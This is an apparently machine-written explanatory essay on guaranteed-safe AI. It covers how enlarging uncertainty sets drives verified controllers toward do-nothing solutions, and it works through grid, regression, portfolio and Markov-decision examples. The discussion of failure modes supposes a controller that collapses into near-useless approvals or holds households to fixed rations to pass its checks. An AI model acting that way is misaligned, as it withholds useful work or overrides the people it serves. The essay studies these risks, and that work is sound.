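# Do-nothing solutions under large uncertainty sets in guaranteed-safe AI

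## Guaranteed-safe AI, uncertainty sets and do-nothing solutions

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that act only when a mathematical argument shows the action to be acceptably safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the family its name and a common definition. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They criticise reliance on testing, which can find dangerous behaviour but can't establish what a system will do on inputs that nobody tried. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day. Aircraft and nuclear plants have to pass much more rigorous certification, and the paper argues that AI systems posing comparable dangers should meet a standard at least as strict.

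The argument behind each approval relies on a mathematical model of the world, and every such model is partly wrong. The usual remedy is to require that the action be safe under every model in a collection broad enough to include the truth. As the collection grows, fewer actions meet this requirement, and eventually the only one left may be to do nothing, which is called a do-nothing solution. Whether this defeats the approach depends on how large the collection has to be and what doing nothing involves in each case.

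### The three parts, on a power grid

Electricity grids are a recurring example in this literature. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists real-time power dispatch among the programme's possible applications. Dispatch means deciding, minute by minute, how much each power station and battery feeds into the network so that supply meets demand. For example, an AI controller might propose a new dispatch every five minutes.

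The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the controller's actions affect its surroundings. It includes the layout and capacity of the lines, how fast each generator can change its output, how likely each one is to fail, and some account of demand, wind and sun. Without it, engineers could limit only the controller's commands (for example, never run a generator above its rating), not what those commands do to the network.

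The **safety specification** is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. For the grid, it might require the probability of a blackout in the next hour to stay below one in a million. Choosing that number is a social decision as much as a technical one, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have it made through collective deliberation.

The **verifier** checks the proposed dispatch against the specification, relative to the world model. At best it produces a proof that a small, trusted program can recheck. Weaker versions give an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the right answer with more computing time. Even these weaker results are hard to get when a neural network controls the grid. Ammann warns in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the second edition of the ARIA plan, that proving stability directly may be intractable in that case. Her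 alternative is a neural certificate, a learned mathematical object whose existence implies stability and which is far easier to check than to find.

If the check succeeds, the dispatch goes to the power stations. If it fails, the system takes its **default action**, which is what it does when no other action is approved, such as stopping, refusing, or handing over to a person. Here the default might be to keep the current schedule and call the human operators. Some systems need a backup controller to make the default safe, because a car at speed, for example, cannot safely switch itself off.

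Most of the trouble comes from a further requirement in the definition, that the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, "conservatively overapproximate" those effects. To overapproximate is to include more behaviours than the real system can show. If engineers know only that a power line's true capacity lies between 95 and 105 megawatts, the model keeps every value in that range. If demand has never jumped by more than 3 per cent in five minutes, the model might allow jumps of 5 per cent. Because the model includes everything that can happen, a proof that holds for the model also holds for the grid. According to ARIA's page on *Funded projects*, its theory teams have the job of finding mathematical languages that can "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications.

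Human behaviour is the hardest part to overapproximate tightly. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both readable and highly accurate, because such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. They suggest that the model define a set of things each person might do, instead of predicting what each person will do. The verifier must then check that the specification holds for everything in the set. This keeps the model readable but makes the set very wide.

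### The robust problem

The **uncertainty set** is the collection of world models, or parameter values, under all of which the guarantee must hold. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a single world model can contain this set. The model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next, instead of the single distribution that an ordinary probabilistic model would return.

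A set can represent uncertainty when there is no good basis for a single probability distribution over all the possibilities. A forecaster can use decades of cloud cover records to put sensible odds on tomorrow afternoon, but there is nothing comparable for predicting the next move of a hacker who has taken over several thousand home batteries. Uncertainty to which no one assigns probabilities is called **Knightian uncertainty**, after the economist Frank Knight. Dalrymple gives a mathematical reason for keeping it separate: some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure, so even "treat them all as equally likely" has no definite meaning.

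The controller's task can now be put in one line. A policy is a rule that picks an action from what the system has observed so far. Let Π be the available policies and U the uncertainty set. Let u(π) be the usefulness of policy π (money saved, for instance, on the operators' best estimate of conditions), let h(π, m) be the probability of harm if π runs in a world that model m describes correctly, and let δ be the highest acceptable probability of harm. The problem is then:

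maximise u(π) over all π in Π, subject to h(π, m) ≤ δ for every m in U.

The condition after "subject to" is a **robust constraint**, a requirement that must hold for every member of the uncertainty set. The policies that meet it make up the **feasible set**. A do-nothing solution arises when the default action is the only feasible option or the most useful feasible one.

Because the condition must hold "for every m in U", a policy is rejected if it fails under even one model in U, however absurd the engineers think that model is.

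### Why the set grows

A proof relative to one model shows that harm stays under the limit if the world behaves as the model describes. If the world behaves differently, the proof guarantees nothing about what happens, even if every step is valid. Suppose a line can carry 100 megawatts and, according to the model, the controller's preferred dispatch loads it to 98. Since the last survey, households at one end have installed solar panels that the model lacks, and on a bright afternoon these push another 5 megawatts onto the line. The true load is 103 megawatts, so the verifier has certified a dispatch that overloads the line. Dalrymple's list of grid problems includes keeping network models up to date with new rooftop solar. Events outside the grid can also make the model wrong, as when a lockdown during an epidemic changes the pattern of demand.

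Optimisation makes this problem worse. Spare capacity costs money, so a controller that searches for the cheapest dispatch the constraint allows will tend to end up close to the limit, where a small error is enough to cross it.

Skalse's 2024 forum post *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* announced the paper. In the comments, a reader raised the general objection that a guarantee based on a model is of doubtful use if nobody knows what happens when reality departs from that model. A co-author replied that a guarantee need not assume a fully accurate model, citing cryptography and verified aircraft controllers, and that engineers can watch for signs of error while the system runs.

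Enlarging the uncertainty set U is the natural way to get a guarantee that requires less accuracy. Let m* be the model that describes the world correctly. If m* is in U and the constraint holds for every model in U, then it holds for m*. Nobody needs to know which model in U is m*. In the example, if U admits errors of up to 5 megawatts on the line, the controller may plan for no more than 95 megawatts, and the forgotten solar panels don't push the line over its limit.

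No proof can establish that the true model m* lies in the uncertainty set U, because that is a claim about the world and the verifier has access only to the models. A cautious developer can respond to doubt by adding more models to U, and each addition makes the guarantee easier to believe. But additions can only shrink the set of feasible policies, since any policy that is safe under every model in a set is also safe under every model in its subsets. **Collapse** is the point at which U is so large that no feasible policy does anything useful.

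The framework already includes the most extreme uncertainty set. Dalrymple and colleagues grade approaches to world modelling from Level 0, with no model at all, to Level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world, so the set is certain to contain the truth. They think Level 5 may suit a system's sensors, but say it is out of reach for social phenomena. It would be hopeless for dispatch, because in some possible worlds the lines melt under any load.

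*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the strength of the guarantee reflects the model's reliability. This addresses honesty about risk, but it leaves open how much useful activity would still be possible once the uncertainty is included. The paper also argues that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous must live in a world that can be modelled accurately. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the AI might predict well by means that no human can audit, whereas the framework needs a model that people can inspect and trust. One commenter in a discussion of the paper on the GreaterWrong site thought an interpretable model as predictive as the AI itself "very likely to be totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI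 labour.

### Four bad outcomes

People who worry about paralysis in these systems can mean several different things, and the remedies differ.

The feasible set may be **empty**. If U contains a storm that brings down two major lines, there may be no dispatch that keeps the probability of a blackout under one in a million, including the one already scheduled. The constraint then gives no guidance, and whatever happens on the grid in the next five minutes happens without a guarantee. A system's **slack** is the margin by which the default action satisfies the constraint under the worst model in the set. If the slack is positive, the feasible set contains at least the default action.

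Alternatively, **only the default action** may remain. The guarantee still holds, but the verifier rejects every dispatch the controller proposes, and the human operators run the grid as they did before they had the controller. In the forum thread, Dalrymple himself called this the most likely way for the approach to fail.

A less conspicuous failure occurs when the feasible set is full of outputs that are permitted but nearly useless. The verifier might approve any adjustment of a few kilowatts, because such changes barely depart from a default that has some slack. The system would look successful to someone counting approvals. Similarly, an advisory system could safely forecast that tomorrow's demand will fall between zero and the network's capacity, but the forecast would help nobody. An approval rate therefore cannot show that a system has escaped collapse, which has to be measured by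 how much u(π) exceeds the usefulness of the default.

The remaining possibility is active control. A critic in the same thread, who was concerned about uncertainty in the safety specification as well as about the world, suggested that a sufficiently cautious system might hold the world on **one least-harmful path**, and pointed out that "least harmful" is far from desirable. On the grid, a controller with the authority to disconnect customers could hold every household to a fixed ration. Demand would then vary very little, every model in U would predict nearly the same load on the lines, and the dispatch would pass. A specification that covers blackouts but not rationing would not prevent this.

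Dalrymple answered that such lock-in narrows the range of possible futures much further than is needed to meet a reasonable risk threshold, such as one catastrophe per thousand years. He would give the system an objective that penalises it for changing more about the future than its goal requires and, as a fail-safe, put time limits on what it values. The critic replied that most ways of staying under the threshold might still be highly undesirable, and that a time limit seems to give up any assurance about what happens afterwards. The objection about time limits looks right, at least for a single approval, though Dalrymple and colleagues elsewhere propose deploying a system for a fixed period and verifying it again before it continues. The first objection concerns how much of what people care about a specification can leave out, and changing the size of the set of world models would not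 settle that.

### Better provers and the same world

Finding the proofs looked like one of the main obstacles when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024, but it looks much smaller now. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Days earlier, Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson discusses that proof in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

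This matters for guaranteed-safe AI because a verifier can reject a dispatch for two different reasons. Sometimes the dispatch is safe under every model in U, but the verifier has failed to find the proof. A stronger prover will find it, which enlarges the feasible set available to the controller. In other cases, some model in U leads to a blackout, so there is no proof for any prover to find. A better prover also doesn't make the world model more accurate. Unlike the Riemann zeta function, which is fully specified by its definition, a real grid can differ from its model, for example because it has solar panels that nobody recorded.

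ARIA's own plans have shifted in line with this. In November 2025 it dropped the part of the programme that would have funded a dedicated team to develop machine learning for the safeguarding workflow, because Dalrymple, interviewed in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling, specification and proof. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans will have to audit carefully.

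AI can still help with the model in another way. Dalrymple's original plan had AI systems extract physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, and learn from measurements of a system in operation. A survey of rooftop panels from last week can let a controller work with a smaller U than a survey from three years ago would.

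## How a larger uncertainty set removes useful actions from a single decision

Adding models to the uncertainty set can remove feasible policies but cannot add any, so the usefulness of the best remaining policy can fall but never rise as the set grows.

Adding a model to the uncertainty set often rules out no further policies. This happens when a model already in the set gives every policy an equally bad or worse result, so a set with a million models may be no more restrictive than a set with one. A larger set removes useful actions when it adds models in which those actions turn out badly. Robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics for constraints that must hold for every model in a set, has exact results on how fast this loss grows and what remains at the end.

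### One action and one safety margin

Suppose a battery on the grid can discharge at any fraction x of its full rate, from 0 (the default action) to 1, and earns money in proportion to x. Discharging also changes a critical line's spare capacity, which must not fall below zero and is measured here in units of 100 megawatts. The engineers' best estimate is that full discharge adds 0.3 units, because the battery supplies nearby homes that the line would otherwise serve. But the effect depends on how power flows through the rest of the network, and they know only that it lies within ρ of 0.3. At ρ = 0.5, full discharge could free as much as 80 megawatts on the line or use up as much as 20.

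Let s be the spare capacity when the battery is idle, which is the slack of the default action. Since x is never negative, the worst model is always the one with the lowest effect, and the robust constraint becomes:

(0.3 − ρ)x + s ≥ 0.

The table gives the values of x that satisfy it.

| ρ | s = 0.04 | s = 0 | s = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | only 1 |
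| 0.3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | none |
| 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | only 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | only 0 | none |
| 0.7 | 0 to 0.1 | only 0 | none |

With 4 megawatts to spare (s = 0.04), the controller can choose any x until ρ reaches 0.34. After that, the largest allowed x is 0.04/(ρ − 0.3), which falls to 0.2 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.1 at ρ = 0.7. This limit never reaches zero, however large ρ becomes, because a small enough discharge can't use up 4 megawatts. This is how the permitted but nearly useless outputs described earlier arise.

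With no slack (s = 0), the largest allowed x drops from 1 to 0 as ρ passes 0.3. Below 0.3, the battery reduces the line's load or leaves it unchanged in every model in the set. Above 0.3, the battery adds load in at least one model, so any x above 0 breaks the constraint. Raising a developer's estimate of ρ from 0.29 to 0.31 therefore changes the controller from fully active to idle.

If the line is already overloaded by 10 megawatts (s = −0.1), doing nothing is never feasible, and greater uncertainty at first requires more action. The battery must run at a third of its rate or more when ρ = 0, at half or more when ρ = 0.1, and at its full rate when ρ = 0.2. Past 0.2, no value of x is guaranteed to clear the overload. The system still has to do something, and discharging is still the right choice by the engineers' best estimate, but discharging and sitting idle now both fail the constraint.

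The slack of the default action therefore determines which kind of collapse occurs. If the slack is positive, the decline is gradual. If it is zero, the controller drops suddenly to inaction, and if it is negative, no action is feasible. The slack depends on how people write the specification as well as on the state of the grid. For example, a modest-sounding rule that the controller must never make a blackout more likely than it is under the present schedule sets s to zero by construction and forbids every action that might conceivably do slight harm.

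This example is easier than many real cases in two ways. First, the battery can discharge at any rate, whereas a circuit breaker is either open or closed. If the smallest possible step were x = 0.25, the gradual decline for s = 0.04 would end in a drop to zero at ρ = 0.46. Second, the engineers know s exactly. If they knew it only to within 5 megawatts and their estimate were 4 megawatts, they could not guarantee that even an idle battery is safe.

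### The largest set that leaves anything feasible

The value ρ = 0.2 in the last column of the table is an example of the **radius of robust feasibility**, the largest size to which an uncertainty set of a given shape can grow before the feasible set becomes empty. *The radius of robust feasibility of uncertain mathematical programs* (Goberna, Jeyakumar and colleagues, 2021) surveys the ways of computing it. Liers, Schewe and Thürauf (2020) explain that knowing how large the set can get helps a designer choose one that avoids problems that are "too conservative, intractable, or even infeasible".

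For linear constraints, the radius can be found geometrically. Goberna, Jeyakumar and Li (2020), in *Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs*, give the example of minimizing x subject to 2x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 3. With exact data, x can be anywhere from −3 to 0, and the best choice is −3. With uncertain data, the pair of numbers in each constraint, (2, 0) and (−1, 3), can be wrong by up to a distance r in any direction. If the two pairs are plotted as points in the plane, the radius is the distance from the origin to the region on or above the line segment joining them. The nearest point in that region is (1, 1), so the radius is √2, or about 1.41.

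Shifting both points by (−1, −1), a distance of √2, turns the constraints into x ≤ −1 and −2x ≤ 2, which only x = −1 satisfies. A slightly longer shift in the same direction leaves no x that satisfies both. Any positive r removes the original optimum, x = −3, because it lay exactly on a constraint.

The last action to remain permitted as the uncertainty set grows is therefore the one furthest from the safety limits, which may not be the default action. If another grid schedule stays further from every limit than the present one, a growing uncertainty set will rule out the present schedule first and leave the other as the only permitted choice. More caution can force either inaction or intervention, depending on which option has the larger safety margin.

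Goberna and colleagues also prove that the radius is positive whenever some option satisfies every constraint with room to spare on the best estimate of the data. The radius is zero for a pair of constraints that together force x to equal exactly 0, because any error makes them inconsistent. A grid specification that required supply to equal demand exactly would also have a radius of zero, so engineers have to allow a tolerance before any robust guarantee is possible.

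How quickly the best achievable objective value worsens as the uncertainty set grows towards the radius depends on the problem. In their survey, Goberna and colleagues give the toy problem of minimising x² with x between 0 and 2, where every coefficient in the two constraints may be off by up to α. The permitted range shrinks to the interval from α/(1 − α) to (2 − α)/(1 + α), and closes at x = 1 when α = 1/2. The minimum of x² has by then risen from 0 to 1. At α = 1/3, two-thirds of the way to the radius, it has risen only to 1/4, and the last quarter of the rise comes in the final 7 per cent of the distance, so a trial with a moderate uncertainty set would look reassuring. The battery with s = 0.04 has the opposite pattern, since it loses more than half of its range between ρ = 0.34 and ρ = 0.4. There is no general rule for extrapolating from a small set to a large one, so a developer would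 have to compute the whole curve.

The radius needs an adjustment for do-nothing solutions. In the battery example with s = 0.04 it is infinite, because the idle battery remains feasible for every ρ, yet nearly all the usefulness has gone by ρ = 0.7. Adding the least acceptable usefulness as a constraint fixes this. If a discharge below x = 0.2 isn't worth having, then requiring x ≥ 0.2 brings the radius down to 0.5, beyond which no worthwhile discharge is feasible. The theory covers this added constraint, which has no uncertain data in it, because Liers and colleagues extended it to problems in which some constraints are known exactly. A developer could then compare the radius with the errors actually seen in the world model. If the errors are larger, proof search will not find a useful action that passes.

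The formulas cover linear and convex constraints and, to some extent, problems with integer variables. A neural network controlling a nonlinear grid is neither linear nor convex. The radius is still well defined in that case, but nobody has a formula for it.

### When zero becomes the best answer

In the examples so far, a hard constraint causes the inaction. Worst-case reasoning can also lead to inaction without any constraint, when the default is the best option. The clearest example is fitting a line to data.

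Suppose a forecaster predicts electricity demand from measurements such as temperature and wind. The vector b holds past demand (as differences from the average), and the matrix A has one column per predictor. Ordinary least squares picks the vector of weights x that minimises the error ‖Ax − b‖, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Now suppose the predictors were measured badly, so that the true matrix is A + Δ for some unknown Δ of size at most ρ. *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data* (El Ghaoui and Lebret, 1997) chooses the weights that minimise the worst error over all such matrices. *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties* (Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues, 1997) independently solves a similar problem.

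Their results imply that once ρ reaches ‖Aᵀb‖/‖b‖, the best weights are all zero, so the forecaster should ignore every measurement and always predict the average. Sayed, Garulli and Chandrasekaran state this threshold as a theorem in *Iterative Solutions of Min-Max Parameter Estimation with Bounded Data Uncertainties*. A short derivation shows where it comes from.

First, find the worst error for a fixed x. An error Δ of size ρ can move the prediction Ax by at most ρ‖x‖, and it does the most harm when it moves the prediction directly away from b. The worst-case error is therefore

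‖Ax − b‖ + ρ‖x‖.

Next, bound the first term from below. The length of the vector b − Ax is at least its component in the direction of b, so

‖Ax − b‖ ≥ ‖b‖ − (Aᵀb)·x/‖b‖ ≥ ‖b‖ − τ‖x‖, where τ = ‖Aᵀb‖/‖b‖.

Adding ρ‖x‖ to both sides shows that the worst-case error is at least ‖b‖ + (ρ − τ)‖x‖. At x = 0 it is exactly ‖b‖. If ρ ≥ τ, no x has a lower worst-case error than x = 0. If ρ < τ, a small step from zero in the direction Aᵀb lowers the worst-case error at a rate of τ − ρ per unit length.

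The threshold τ is the size of the smallest error in A that would make every predictor completely uncorrelated with demand. Zero becomes optimal as soon as the uncertainty set includes a world in which the measurements carry no information about demand. The battery with s = 0 fails for much the same reason, since its limit drops to zero once the set includes a world in which discharging does harm. In both cases, a wide enough set removes the useful action even when the signal is real and the best estimate is favourable.

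Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that an error of bounded size in the target b adds the same amount to the worst-case error of every x, so it doesn't affect which x the forecaster chooses. Uncertainty that affects acting and not acting equally can therefore be very large without pushing the system towards inaction, provided there is no hard limit. With a hard limit, the same uncertainty uses up slack and can make every option infeasible.

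*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) shows that the shape of the uncertainty set determines how the weights go to zero. Each column of A can be wrong by up to c, regardless of the errors in the other columns. The worst-case error is then ‖Ax − b‖ plus c times the sum of the absolute weights. Minimizing this is a version of the lasso, a standard statistical method that sets some weights exactly to zero. The equivalence now appears in the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026). In effect, a predictor keeps a nonzero weight only if it is relevant under every permitted error.

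For example, suppose there are three observations, b = (2, 1, 2), and two predictors with columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If a single limit ρ applies to the whole matrix, the two weights shrink in a constant ratio of 2 to 1 as ρ grows, and both reach zero when ρ is √5/3, or about 0.75. If a separate limit c applies to each column, the weaker predictor drops out at c = 0.41 and the stronger one at c = 0.67. An AI system built on the second kind of set would lose its doubtful actions first and keep the well-supported ones longer, which is much better than losing them all at once.

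### When equal shares become the best answer

In regression, a weight of zero exposes the forecaster to no error in the predictors. When every option is exposed to error, worst-case reasoning leads to a different choice. In *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011) considered an investor who must divide a fixed sum among N assets. The investor has an estimated probability distribution for the returns and wants the portfolio with the lowest risk under the worst distribution within a distance κ of the estimate. As κ grows, the best portfolio approaches equal shares in all N assets.

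The mechanism resembles the regression result. For a broad class of risk measures, the worst-case risk of a portfolio equals its estimated risk plus a penalty, which is κ times a constant times the size of the weight vector. In one version of the problem, the size is the largest single weight, because the worst distribution concentrates its losses on the biggest holdings. Since the weights must add up to one, the penalty is smallest when they are all equal. The estimated risk determines the portfolio when κ is small, but when κ is large the penalty does, and what the investor knew about the individual assets no longer affects the choice.

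Pflug and colleagues tested this on 151 weekly returns, from January 2007 to October 2010, for seven indices covering stocks, bonds, gold and property. For a risk measure that averages the worst losses, an equal split across the indices became exactly optimal at κ = 0.026, so the data no longer affected the choice. This was about a third of the distance at which their theorem guaranteed it, 0.0734. For a risk measure based on the mean and standard deviation, the portfolio quickly came close to an equal split but did not seem to ever reach it exactly.

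*Even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if doing nothing is just one of N options and is as ambiguous as the rest, it should get only a 1/N share, so deep uncertainty does not justify paralysis. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on that equal ambiguity. If the investor has a cash account whose return is known exactly, the penalty applies only to the other holdings. The investor can then avoid the penalty by holding only cash, and for large enough κ this is the best portfolio. Handing the grid back to its human operators is closer to holding cash than to holding a share index, since decades of records show how they perform. In an emergency that no operator has seen before, it would be more like another risky asset.

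The theorem also assumes that actions can be mixed. An investor can split money equally among seven indexes, but a controller can't partly open a circuit breaker, and a blend of several grid schedules might violate a limit that each schedule respects on its own. The theorem describes how preferences change as ambiguity grows, and it doesn't include a safety constraint.

### The shape of the set

The equal-shares result depends on how the investor measures the distance between distributions. Pflug and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far, on average, the outcomes of one distribution must move to produce the other. They point out that their proof doesn't carry over to the Kullback–Leibler distance, a common alternative. Pflug and Pohl (2017) observe in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization* that the behaviour of each asset on its own can often be estimated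 with high accuracy. An investor whose uncertainty set lets those individual distributions vary may therefore be guarding against errors that the data already exclude.

In constrained problems, the shape of the uncertainty set can determine whether any useful action is feasible. The oldest approach, which Allen Soyster published in 1973, gives each uncertain number a range and requires the constraint to hold even when all of them take their worst values at once. It needs no probabilities and no judgement about which errors tend to occur together. With hundreds of uncertain numbers, though, it guards against a combination that may be extremely unlikely.

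Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a way round this in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The designer picks a number Γ, the **budget of uncertainty**, and the constraint must hold when any Γ or fewer of the uncertain parameters take their worst values at once. With Γ = 0, the constraint only has to hold for the estimated values, and setting Γ to the number of uncertain parameters gives Soyster's model. The problem stays linear, so it remains easy to solve.

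One of their examples is a loading problem with 200 items, each with a value and an uncertain weight that may be up to 10 per cent above or below its estimate. The aim is to load as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Protecting against all 200 items being at their heaviest reduces the loaded value by 5.5 per cent. With the budget Γ at about 37, the reduction is 1.54 per cent, and the probability of exceeding the limit is at most 0.57 per cent. Even full protection gives up little value here, because no weight can be far from its estimate. The budget makes more difference when individual errors are large.

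The battery example shows the size of the difference when 100 small batteries replace the single one. They all discharge at the same rate x, and each has a hundredth of the original effect and its own separate uncertainty. Under Soyster's model with ρ = 0.5 and s = 0, all 100 can add load to the line, so the only feasible choice is x = 0. With Γ = 49, the worst case is that 49 batteries have the lowest possible effect and 51 behave as estimated. The overall effect is then 0.3 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.055 per unit of x, which is positive, so the batteries may run at their full rate. The value of ρ at which x suddenly drops to 0 rises from 0.3 to about 0.61. By Bertsimas and Sim's bound, the probability of overloading the line is still below one in a million.

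That probability holds only if the errors are independent and equally likely to be above or below the estimate. Independence is a strong assumption for batteries behind the same line. If the engineers have misjudged how power flows through the surrounding network, they have probably misjudged it in the same direction for all 100 batteries. If that happens once in a thousand periods, the chance of an overload is about one in a thousand, regardless of the bound. Xu and colleagues likewise recommend sets that link the errors of different predictors to make the answer less conservative, but only for users who have additional information about how the errors behave.

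The budget also guarantees, without relying on probabilities, that the line is safe as long as no more than 49 of the batteries misbehave, even if an intruder picks which ones. This may be the more natural interpretation of the budget for an attack, because security engineers can sometimes limit how many devices one intruder could take over. Batteries from several manufacturers, each with separate passwords and update servers, might justify a Γ of 49. If all 100 get their software from the same server, an intruder who controls that server controls all of them, so the only defensible budget is 100.

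## How model error accumulates over many steps

A controller that issues a new dispatch every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. A guarantee for one decision covers very little of the day, because a long run gives errors more chances to occur and each error can change the situation for the next decision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that prediction errors can add up over a long simulated sequence. A planner searching for the best sequence also tends to favour those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

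### A small chance of error at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound in a footnote. Suppose a verifier has proved that a policy is safe for n steps relative to the world model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Then the policy is safe in the real world for all n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This bound is the chance that the model is right at the first step, times the chance that it is right at the second, and so on. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.37. On the grid, 1,000 steps take three and a half days. A 99 per cent guarantee needs an ε of about one in 100,000 over the same period and about one in ten million over a year.

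The multiplication is valid if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened yet. An average error rate isn't enough. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a neighbourhood has solar panels that the model omits, and that the model is wrong at every step if it does and right at every step otherwise. The chance of 1,000 steps without an error is then 99.9 per cent. If instead every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one error, at a random step, the average rate is the same but no run is free of errors.

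The bound also counts every error as a disaster. If the system has enough slack to tolerate 99 of every 100 errors, the policy in the first example stays safe for 1,000 steps with probability 0.99 instead of 0.37.

A larger uncertainty set lowers ε, because the model is then wrong only when reality falls outside the set. How much larger it must be depends on how common extreme errors are. If errors follow a bell curve, cutting ε from 0.001 to 0.00001 requires widening the range by about a third, from 3.3 to 4.4 standard deviations. If the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x², the range has to be ten times as wide. In the earlier battery example with no slack, a tenfold increase from ρ = 0.05 to ρ = 0.5 takes the battery from its full rate to idle. Storms and cyberattacks probably put a grid closer to the 1/x² case.

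### The worst case chosen afresh in every state

A **Markov decision process** is the standard mathematical model of a sequence of decisions. At each step the system is in some state s, the controller picks an action a, and the next state s′ follows probabilities that depend only on s and a. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the engineers know only that these probabilities belong to a set U(s, a). Let V_t(s) be the best total reward that the controller can guarantee from state s with t steps left, and let r(s, a) be the reward for one step. Then

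V_t(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V_{t−1}(s′) }.

A computer can work backwards from the last step, solving a small worst-case problem for each state and action. Garud Iyengar published this method in 2005, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published it independently the same year.

The method relies on **rectangularity**, the assumption that the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in any other. Suppose two unknown probabilities each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If they are unrelated, the possible pairs fill a square. If both depend on the same unknown quantity, the possible pairs may form only a line across the square. A rectangular model includes the whole square, so it contains the true pair but also many pairs that the engineers know to be impossible.

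For example, suppose a robot inspects machinery on a walkway by repeatedly moving 1 metre right, then 1 metre left. Its wheels are slightly the wrong size, which makes every move too long or too short by the same unknown percentage, at most 5 per cent. The walkway ends 1.5 metres to the right of the starting point. Because the error is constant, each left move exactly undoes the right move before it, and the robot never gets more than 1.05 metres from its starting point.

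In a rectangular model, the error can change at each step. Every right move can then be 1.05 metres long and every left move 0.95 metres, so the robot drifts 10 centimetres to the right with each pair of moves. The eleventh move can take it to 1.55 metres, past the edge. The verifier therefore rejects any plan of more than ten moves, although no wheel size would make the robot fall.

The rejected plan is safe only if the error is constant. If the error varied at random between −5 and 5 centimetres, the typical drift after 1,000 moves would be about 0.9 metres, enough to take the robot off the walkway, and the worst case would be 50 metres. Rectangularity is too pessimistic an assumption for both constant and random errors.

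In this example, feedback helps more than a better uncertainty set. If the robot measures its position before each move and corrects its aim, it never passes 1.06 metres, even when the error takes its worst value every time. The rectangular verifier would approve that policy for any number of moves. Rectangularity is most limiting when a controller can't observe the results of its actions or can't correct them in time.

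### Less pessimistic sets and what they cost

Dropping rectangularity makes the computation much harder. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013) that, for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy is NP-hard. No known method therefore avoids explosive growth in computing time on the hardest large problems. The walkway robot is easy because wheel size is the only unknown, so a verifier can check the plan across the whole range of sizes. A grid may have hundreds of unknowns that affect thousands of states together.

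Some intermediate sets keep the computation manageable. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu assume that the system departs from its expected behaviour at most D times in total. This limit is similar to Bertsimas and Sim's budget, but applies over time. The backwards calculation works again if each state includes a counter of the departures still allowed, which requires D + 1 copies of every state. With D = 8, the walkway robot gets no further than 1.4 metres, and a plan of any length passes.

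But that approval would rest on a false assumption. A wheel of the wrong size makes every move wrong, not just eight, so the set leaves out the robot's actual situation. The plan happens to be safe, but the proof doesn't show it. A budget suits rare, separate faults, such as a failed generator, and is a poor fit for a lasting error in the model.

Vineet Goyal and Julien Grand-Clément handle lasting errors better in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* (2023). In their model, the transition probabilities in all states depend on a small number of shared factors, so an error in one factor affects many states at once. They can compute the best policy efficiently as long as the uncertainty about each factor is unrelated to the uncertainty about the others. For the grid, engineers would have to find a few such factors and justify treating them as unrelated. If demand and line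 capacity were separate factors, a heatwave that raises demand and reduces capacity would break that assumption.

### States from which safety can last

A controller can pass a safety check at one step and still end up in a state with no safe action left. Control engineers guard against this with a **robust invariant set**, a set of states that some policy can keep the system inside for ever, whatever disturbances occur.

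Suppose a chemical reactor's temperature must stay within 1 unit of its target. If x is the present deviation from the target, the next one is

1.5x + u + w.

Without control, a deviation grows by half at every step. The controller can add a correction u of up to 0.6 in either direction. The disturbance w can be as large as d, and the controller observes w only afterwards.

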